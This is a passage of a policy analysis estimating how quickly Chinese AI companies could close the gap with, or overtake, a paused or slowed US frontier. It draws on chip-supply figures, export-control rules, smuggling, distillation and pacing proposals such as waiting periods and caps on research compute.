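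Huawei's software is a further obstacle to training on Ascends. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have since worked with Huawei on better systems. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Counting every Ascend at its full rated speed therefore overstates the computing power a Chinese company could put into a new frontier model during a pause.

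### Which limits would ease, and when

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output now, but it will ease gradually. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026 and would get nine times as much in 2028.

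Equipment takes longer, as SMIC waits more than 24 months for some machines, according to 24 Ore's *SMIC* (2026), an Albanian summary of a Reuters report. One ordered on 1 January 2027 would arrive in 2029. The most advanced printing machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, which is not allowed to sell them to China. Epoch expects China to have its own versions after 2030 and thinks SMIC will be stuck at the equivalent of 5 nanometres until then. More practice and smaller dies can raise yields sooner, but if memory is short, Huawei could not use most of the extra dies.

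In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack its logic dies as well, which would fit more transistors into each chip without better lithography machines. The first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Licensed Nvidia chips

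American chips matter more to China than Chinese ones in the short run. They will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours.

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory. The rule limits sales to China to half of those to American customers, which would allow about 890,000 chips, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. That is as much compute as Huawei's entire output in 2026. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order and that the chips will not serve military or intelligence purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy*.

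Very few H200s have reached China, because Beijing has held its companies back from buying them. By late summer Nvidia had begun to deliver small batches, worth less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. This supply could grow faster than any other, because it needs only permission from Beijing and licences from Washington, not a new factory. A long American pause might tempt Beijing to give that permission, since extra chips would then be more valuable to Chinese companies.

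Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. The cards are made for games and design work and fall just under the export limits. If each has a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, together they add about 0.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Smuggling

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A ChinaTalk simulation in April estimated about 450,000, of which 312,000 entered China in 2025. Its median for 2025 had been 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server company Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

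Trade statistics provide independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and the Malaysian government began to require export permits, 80,000 Hours reports. Some smugglers evidently found other routes, because investigators recently discovered Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H200, in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

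Smugglers also bring high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese producers could supply to it. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Rented chips and the November rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s in November. Most of the sites it could trace are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

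Under a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

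ChinaTalk found several weak points in the rule. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, and ByteDance could claim that its chips recommend TikTok videos. ByteDance is probably the customer that provides 69 per cent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor. An operator without a licence risks losing only future chip shipments, so one with no plans to expand might keep its Chinese customers.

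The rule's effect on China depends on how well the Commerce Department enforces it. In ChinaTalk's model, China's frontier compute is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks. At that rate, the rule would have to block about half of the rented compute to cause a six-month delay. The department had already returned applications by ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled the rented total.

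Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5 is the first public sign that the new restrictions are having an effect. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release the model in November. One of Reuters' sources said that the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond, according to VOA. The rule cannot have caused the whole delay, because it was only a week old when Reuters published this on 26 November, and existing operators still had almost three months to apply. Some companies that rent out chips had pulled back from Chinese customers earlier. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and Nvidia told data-centre operators that month that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese customers.

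Moonshot has more to lose. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Triolo also thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than their rivals do. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If the claim is true, the Chinese company that had come closest to the American frontier in 2026 is also among the most exposed to the rule.

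### China's share after 6, 12 and 24 months

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That is about one million H100-equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million. Adding Epoch's figure of 0.66 million for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's April estimate of one million for rented chips brings China's total to 2.7 million, or 13 per cent. ChinaTalk's own total was 2.8 million.

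China's total at the start of 2027 would be about six million chips if the 1.2 million rented ones are a fifth of it, as ChinaTalk estimates. Adding the year's new supply to the 2.8 million instead gives about 4.7 million. That new supply is 0.9 million chips from Huawei, 0.2 million from other Chinese designers, 0.3 million in graphics cards, 0.3 million smuggled and 0.2 million more rented. The calculation below starts from 5.5 million.

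The world total grows much faster. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, and at a steady growth rate it would make just under 50 million in 2027. If Google, Amazon and AMD together make half as many as Nvidia, the world total would grow by 35 million in 2026, 70 million in 2027 and 145 million in 2028. It would then be 55 million when the pause begins on 1 January 2027, and China's share would be 10 per cent.

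In the first scenario, controls hold. The United States enforces the rental rule, so rented compute falls from 1.2 million to 0.2 million H100-equivalents by July, and China gets no H200s or smuggled chips. In the second, controls fail. Beijing accepts the full H200 quota every year, smuggling continues at about the top of ChinaTalk's range for 2025, and Huawei gets as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM. Rented compute grows by two million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the size of the rejected ByteDance and Alibaba order plus the pace at which the Malaysian and Indonesian sites expanded in 2026. The table gives the yearly changes in millions of H100-equivalents.

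| Source of compute | Controls hold, 2027 | Controls hold, 2028 | Controls fail, 2027 | Controls fail, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips with HBM | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Huawei chips with slower memory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other Chinese designers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Graphics cards under the limit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H200s | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
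| Rented chips | −1.0 | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Total change | 0.3 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

China's stock is the starting 5.5 million chips plus these changes, and its share is that stock divided by the world stock. For July 2027, the calculation assumes that 30 million of the year's 70 million new chips have arrived worldwide. It also assumes that China has received 0.5 million if controls hold, and half of its supply for the year if they fail.

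| Date | World stock, millions | China if controls hold | China if controls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 55 | 5.5 million, 10% | 5.5 million, 10% |
| 1 July 2027 (6 months) | 85 | 5.0 million, 5.9% | 8.1 million, 9.5% |
| 1 January 2028 (12 months) | 125 | 5.8 million, 4.6% | 10.7 million, 8.6% |
| 1 January 2029 (24 months) | 270 | 8.0 million, 3.0% | 17.4 million, 6.4% |

If controls hold, Chinese companies have fewer chips six months into the pause than on its first day, and only slightly more after a year. If controls fail, the Chinese stock almost doubles in a year and triples in two. China's share falls in both cases because Nvidia's output grows quickly.

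That growth depends on American demand, which a pause might weaken. US companies buy chips partly to train larger models, and a company that stopped training them might order fewer. They also need chips to serve customers, and Amazon has said it will not have enough for that in 2026 or 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. But if world output stayed at the 2026 level of 35 million chips a year, the world stock would be only 90 million after 12 months and 125 million after 24. China's share would then be about 6 per cent at both dates if controls held. If they failed, it would rise from 10 per cent at the start to 12 per cent after a year and 14 per cent after two.

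## How fast China would close a frozen gap

During a pause, Chinese companies would probably hold a shrinking share of the world's chips, but the frontier would stop moving. For three starting leads (L) and two catch-up rates (r), the table gives the lead left after a pause of P months, L − r × P, and the time to parity, L ÷ r. The starting leads are four months, roughly how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best released US models; seven months, Epoch's average lag; and nine months, which adds two for models that US companies keep in-house. A negative lead means China is ahead.

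| Lead at the start, in months | Catch-up rate | After 3 months | After 6 | After 12 | After 24 | China draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −8 | −20 | 4 months |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −5 | −17 | 7 months |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 3 | −3 | −15 | 9 months |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | −8 | 8 months |
| 7 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 | −5 | 14 months |
| 9 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 18 months |

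In every row, the United States is still ahead after a three-month pause and behind after a two-year pause. For a one-year pause, the result depends more on how fast China closes the gap than on the size of the lead. At a rate of 1, increasing the lead from seven months to nine delays parity by two months, while halving the rate with a seven-month lead delays it by seven months. The negative figures are the least reliable because they assume that Chinese companies would keep the same speed after taking the lead.

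### Why most people assume a rate of 1

People who subtract the length of a pause directly from the lead assume a catch-up rate of 1, usually without saying so. The assumption has some basis, because China's lag has shown no clear trend since 2024. A follower that stays seven months behind for a year has covered a year of the leader's progress in that year, so China's average rate since 2024 must have been close to 1.

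Some measurements give a higher rate of Chinese progress. AISI's estimate of China's lag in cyber capabilities shrank by two and a half months in roughly a year, based on the midpoints of the ranges NDTV reported. Chinese models therefore covered about 14.5 months of US progress in 12 months, or 1.2 times the US pace. Moonshot's last two flagship models give the same ratio. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after Kimi K3 with a reported score 4.7 points higher, which is 17 points a year against 14 for the US frontier. Two releases are weak evidence, though, and K3.1 Pro's score is poorly sourced.

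The rate also depends on whose progress counts as the US pace. scaling01 found that Anthropic gained 25 points a year, with Claude Mythos Preview included, and Moonshot gained 13.8, or only 0.55 times Anthropic's pace. If American progress sped up in the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, China would take longest to cover the last months before a pause, because they would contain the most progress.

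All these rates come from years in which Chinese companies were following a leader that kept advancing. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), argues that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. A pause would cut off little of the US-derived part at first. Smugglers would still bring in chips, and American companies would still sell their existing models. Chinese companies would lose only the better models that would otherwise have followed.

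### What drafting is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month gap implied by compute. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag Epoch measures. The estimate rests partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's outputs.

ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more, because a follower also saves money by waiting. American companies pay high prices for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error). Suppliers often sell the same material months later to many more buyers at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely.

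Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The article starts from a gap of three to six months, so the doubled gap would be at most 12 months. Astral Codex Ten supposes a much larger effect, with China using smuggled chips and stolen advances to hold the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Those figures are a poor guide to the present because Chinese models are already closer than that. All of these estimates are untested, since no leading Chinese company has had to work without American models for any length of time.

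Distillation is so valuable because it transfers skills that American companies now spend heavily to develop. Those companies devote more than half of their computing resources to reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A rival can copy the results of that training from a model's answers far more cheaply than it could repeat the training. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

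Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the gains from distillation can be very large for abilities a company has no complete training process for, but it describes most distillation as routine work on existing data. The 6.5-month figure therefore averages over abilities that American models improve by very different amounts.

The formula's starting lead is the seven months that analysts measure. The 13-month figure is how far behind Chinese companies would be if they had never benefited from following a leader. They did follow one, and their models would not get worse when a pause began. Losing a leader to follow would slow their later progress, so that effect belongs in the rate. Using 13 months with a rate of 1 would wrongly show the United States a month ahead after a one-year pause, whereas a seven-month lead at the same rate puts China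 five months ahead.

### Drawing level

A Chinese company that is seven months behind can learn from seven months of better American models. As long as American companies keep selling those models, it can keep learning from them until it has almost matched the best one. Its catch-up rate would therefore stay near 1 at first and fall as it ran out of better models to copy.

China may be slow to close the last part of the gap even if it has a model to copy. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, with a distilled model of nearly the same size. On a school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and the distilled model 72.6. On the science questions in GPQA, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and the distilled model 62.1. Smaller distilled models did worse. To make up the difference, a Chinese company has to run its own large-scale reinforcement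 learning, which requires chips it lacks.

American companies could also make copying harder. They now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around these measures. OpenAI says hired testers extracted hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent, ChinaTalk reports.

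The effect of restricting distillation depends on how much data a distiller needs. According to Epoch AI, about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. Cutting MiniMax's total by 90 per cent would leave ten billion tokens, and cutting it by 99 per cent would leave one billion. Copying a broad frontier model probably takes more data than copying R1, so either cut could hinder a distiller.

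A pause would weaken these defences over time. Normally a distiller's data goes out of date within months, because the leader releases a better model. During a pause, the data would stay useful, and a company that could collect only a little each week would eventually have enough.

Programming is the hardest ability to protect. Most of the tools a coding model uses run on the customer's computer, so the customer sees every file it edits and every test it runs. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it, even without the model's hidden reasoning. ChinaTalk finds that programming is where Chinese companies appear to have learned most from American models and where they are closest to the United States. They would probably catch up in programming first.

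Unreleased models could take longer to match, because a rival cannot query a model it can't buy access to. Suppose the lead is nine months, two of them from models that US companies keep in-house. If China covered the first seven at a rate of one month of progress per month and the last two at half that rate, it would draw level after 11 months instead of nine. The extra two months would disappear if the companies sold access to those models during the pause, which a ban on further development need not prevent.

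Theft could remove the whole lead at once. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage, distillation and the pursuit of foreign chips as the ways China tries to get around export controls. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal a model's weights, and cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that AI companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state. A stolen copy of the best American model would normally soon be outdated, but during a pause it would stay at the frontier until work resumed. Parrack also argues that a slowdown gives the companies time to improve their security, so the overall effect on theft depends on whether they use that time.

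### Passing

Copying cannot take a company beyond the model it copies. Epoch AI argues that a company with little compute could take the lead only by finding better methods and data faster than the leaders do. It adds that catching up makes it easier to overtake them later.

Some people in Chinese AI share this concern. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

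AI Under Heaven concludes that an American slowdown might do little harm, because the United States is likely to stay in front for as long as Chinese companies feel pressure to copy it. Hindustan Times relays a similar argument, which compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who never overtakes the boat. The comparison goes too far if it means that China would stop when America did, because Chinese companies have their own chips and researchers. They copy partly because it is the fastest and safest choice, and they could no longer do so once they had matched the best American models. ByteDance's ban suggests that at least one company with the money to work independently already prefers to.

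The Institute for Progress's numbers allow a rough calculation of when China would draw level with a frozen American frontier and when it would start to pass it. The Institute estimates that distillation works like having four times as many chips. Suppose also that distillation can never make a model better than its teacher. At the start of the pause, a Chinese company has a sixteenth of the American effective compute. Distillation makes that worth a quarter, which puts the company 6.5 months behind. At the pace the Institute's figures imply, the company's effective compute grows fourfold every 6.5 months. It would therefore draw level after 6.5 months with the help of distillation, and start to pass after 13, when it could have built the frontier model without distillation. At half that pace, it would draw level after 13 months and start to pass after 26.

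Only this calculation should combine 13 months with a rate of 1, and it gives the time China would take to pass the frontier, not to draw level with it. Thirteen months is also close to an upper limit at that rate, because a company that had reached the frontier would keep what it had learned and could start its own reinforcement learning from there, as Chinese companies already do with distilled models. At a rate of 1, China would therefore start to pass the frontier between 6.5 and 13 months after the pause began.

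### China's own speed

Beyond the frozen frontier, Chinese companies would have only their own rate of progress. Chip and algorithm growth give a rough estimate of it. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as the conversion from compute to months assumes, then China's speed relative to the earlier US pace is:

own speed = ln(yearly growth of China's effective compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth of US effective compute before the pause)

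Under the supply forecasts for 2027, China's chip stock grows from 5.5 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million if controls hold and to 10.7 million if they fail. The table uses the common estimate of a threefold gain from algorithms. It also includes a twofold gain as an illustration, because Chinese companies cut off from new American methods might manage less.

The US pace before the pause is uncertain too. The conversion from compute to months used 15-fold growth a year, but the supply estimates imply that the world's chip stock grew only about 2.75-fold in 2026. Combined with a threefold gain from better algorithms, that gives 8.25-fold growth. One of the last two columns uses the 15-fold figure and the other uses the 8.25-fold figure.

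| China's chips in 2027 | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in China's effective compute | Own speed, if the US pace was 15-fold | Own speed, if it was 8.25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| controls hold | 2 times | 2.1 times | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| controls hold | 3 times | 3.2 times | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| controls fail | 2 times | 3.9 times | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| controls fail | 3 times | 5.8 times | 0.65 | 0.84 |

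China's own speed is between about a quarter and five-sixths of the earlier American pace, with half as a reasonable middle value. All eight results are below the American pace.

The same formula can be checked against 2026. China's chip stock roughly doubled that year, which, combined with threefold algorithmic progress, gives an own speed of 0.65 to 0.84. At that speed, the lag should have grown by two to four months over the year. It didn't grow nearly that much, and it appears to have shrunk, judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro. Drafting probably made up the difference, though an error in the estimates of China's chips could also explain it.

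A more realistic version of the first table assumes that China advances at a rate of 1 up to the frozen frontier and 0.5 beyond it. If the West starts with a seven-month lead, China is two and a half months ahead after a one-year pause and eight and a half months ahead after two years, compared with five and 17 months at a constant rate of 1. China reaches parity on the same date in both versions.

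### What would make China faster or slower

Merging China's AI projects would speed up the strongest one. Parrack's ratios imply that this project has a quarter of China's compute. Giving it all of China's compute would be worth six months of progress at the 15-fold pace. If the merger took place within a one-year pause, it would add about 0.5 to China's average speed for that year and nothing to its speed in later years. The AI Futures Project expects that America would still have more compute after such a merger, but that advantage would not protect American companies during a pause because they would not be using the compute.

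Rapid algorithmic catch-up could push China's rate above 1. MIRI's method gives a 16-fold yearly gain at some levels of capability, which would put the rate just over 1 even if China's chip stock hardly grew. But such gains come from matching levels that somebody has already reached, so they apply while China is catching up to the frozen frontier and are weak evidence about its progress beyond it.

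AI systems that help with AI research would also speed up China's progress, and more so the longer the pause lasted. According to scaling01, the Chinese model Kimi K3 tied with Claude Fable 5 for first place on KernelBench, which tests how well models write the low-level programs researchers need to run experiments quickly on AI chips. Chinese companies could also keep using American models as assistants. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI help with research noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

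Tighter limits on chips and on distillation would slow China down. American enforcement of the November rule on rented chips would have the most effect in the first year, when China has few other new sources of compute. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, says DeepSeek is already having difficulty because American companies hide their models' reasoning. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Both were describing a race in which American companies kept going. The reasons they gave, too few chips and slow progress in making them, would still apply during a pause, but they would slow China's progress without stopping it.

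### After the restart

American companies could keep buying chips during the pause, so they could resume ahead of where they stopped. On the supply forecasts, the stock of chips outside China, most of it in American hands, would grow about 2.4-fold during 2027. By the formula for converting compute into months, a model trained on that many more chips with the same algorithms would be about four months beyond the old frontier. If American researchers could also use a year of better algorithms, at the threefold rate, the model would be almost nine months beyond it. Those algorithms might come from Chinese publications or from whatever small-scale research the pause allowed.

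The table shows where this would leave the two sides after a one-year pause if the lead is seven months at the start, the catch-up rate is 1, the first new American training run takes three months, and China keeps advancing during that run.

| Chinese speed beyond the frozen frontier | China's position three months after the restart | US position, with more chips only | US position, with more chips and better algorithms |
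|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months beyond the old frontier | 4 months behind China | 1 month ahead |
| 0.5 | 4 months beyond the old frontier | level | 5 months ahead |

The jump shrinks if American companies buy fewer chips while they have no new models to train. If world chip output stayed at its 2026 level, extra chips alone would add about two months instead of four. A two-year pause would be harder to recover from, because China would be about 10 to 20 months beyond the old frontier by the time the first new American model was ready, while extra chips would have moved that model only about seven months past it.

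Compute would continue to help after the first new model. Parrack estimates that a leading American company does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that speed, it would make up about half a month of lost ground every month and need eight or nine months to recover from a four-month deficit. He argues from this that the United States could give up some of its lead to work on safety and security and then regain it. He has in mind companies that cap their research spending while they continue to sell AI, so American models would still be improving. A full pause would let China gain more ground before the recovery began.

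The recovered American lead would probably not grow much beyond its old size. Chinese companies would start building on American advances again as soon as the United States was in front, which is how they kept the lag near seven months before. While China was ahead, American companies could build on Chinese advances, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. That advantage would last only as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their models. Epoch AI points to signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases, and a company in the lead would have more reason to close its models.

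Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies only to companies with equally capable models, and he treats losing the lead to China as a separate objection to his argument. If AI systems were doing much of the research by then, the side with better models would have better researchers. If Chinese models made research 1.9 times as productive as American models did, they would cancel the American advantage in speed.

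## How much of the lead slower forms of restraint would cost

Few of the proposals that circulated in 2026 would stop American development outright. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position, but he sees pacing as a choice of speed, faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Several groups have started to define it, and for some of their proposals there are estimates in weeks or months.

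The pause formula needs one more term when American companies keep moving. A pause of T months costs r × T months of lead, where r is China's catch-up rate. If US companies still advance at a fraction p of their earlier speed, the result is:

lead lost = (r − p) × T

If US companies developed AI at half speed for a year and China kept its earlier pace, the lead would shrink by six months. If Chinese companies also slowed to half speed because they had fewer new American models to learn from, the lead would not shrink.

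### Waiting periods before a model may help build the next

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five principles. Three of them (risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with the same access as employees) would delay a company only when a check found a problem. The other two concern speed. One is a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period.

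A company that waits in this way still has the old model's help, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research goes 1.8 times as fast with the old model as it does without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. A company that has to use the old model for 75 days would then lose about a week. If research went three times as fast with the new model, the company would lose 30 days. The rule therefore delays a company little now, and will delay it more as each new model becomes much better at research than the last.

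Using the AI Futures Project's modelling, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

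Lifland acknowledges that these results rest on generous assumptions. The long wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that upgraded its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Each number is the median of a wide range of outcomes.

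In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days if all research stopped during each one. Lifland's figure of four weeks is a third of that because staff keep working with the previous model, and Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety work from the rule.

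If China's timeline did not change, a 60-to-90-day wait would use up about two months of a seven-month lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and 50 to 70 per cent of it by the later milestone. The loss would build up slowly. Members of the AI Futures Project have median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the earlier step of fully automating software engineering, so the loss in 2027 alone could be only weeks. Lifland wants a longer wait because he thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown.

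In August, AI Futures Project had proposed a much stricter version in *How to pace the US frontier*, under which companies would use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about nine months, counting unreleased models, so American researchers would be working with AI assistants no better than China's. With a wait of two or three months, the American assistants would still be six or seven months ahead.

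Under both versions, if companies release their models in the meantime, a Chinese company could buy access to a new American model and use it in its own research while the model's maker was still waiting to do so. The AI Futures Project likes that the public would get models before a company's own researchers do, because society would have more time to respond. But it is a drawback for the lead over China, unless the companies also restrict who can buy access.

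### A six-week delay to one training run

In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January is a smaller sacrifice than the 14-day rule, although it sounds like a bigger one. It would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.

The figure is so small because only the final training run is delayed. Researchers can keep testing new methods and training the models they already have, and they can use the chips reserved for the run for other work. When the run starts, it can use six weeks' worth of better methods. Final training runs also take only a minority of research compute at the companies Epoch AI has studied. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei accepts in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research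 will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

Amodei nonetheless calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The two judgements are compatible, because releasing a flagship model six weeks late can cost a company sales even if later capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Two other decisions may matter more for progress than the postponed run. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and it says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

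Outsiders can't check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date and that Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October mentioned one of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

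### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute would slow all of a company's work on new capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and have an independent auditor verify the totals. Their example company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. A cap would move some of the research compute to serving customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident of any detail of the proposal.

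ChinaTalk argues that such cuts give up less of the lead than they appear to. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous step, so halving compute gives up one doubling. The Institute for Progress estimates that the 16-to-1 American compute advantage, which is four doublings, equals 13 months. By that estimate, each doubling accounts for a little over three months.

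But the 13-month lead is based on compute alone, and China recovers about 6.5 months of it through distillation. In the table, distillation either remains worth 6.5 months whatever the Americans do or always recovers half the gap.

| Share of US research compute given up | Lead from compute alone, in months | Lead left if distillation stays worth 6.5 months | Lead left if distillation recovers half the gap |
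|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| a quarter | 11.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| three-quarters | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. That holds throughout the last column. In the third column, giving up half the compute loses half the lead, and giving up three-quarters loses all of it. The Institute expresses distillation as a fourfold increase in chips, which leads to the third column. The last column is right if copying gets harder as the gap closes. Epoch's finding that a distilled model stays several points short of the model it copies is some evidence that it does.

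On this arithmetic, a company that halves its research compute falls back by about three months and then advances at its old speed, as long as its compute keeps growing as fast as before. A limit on compute growth would instead add to the loss for as long as it lasted. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties the pace of progress to the growth rate of compute, so halving that growth would halve the pace of progress.

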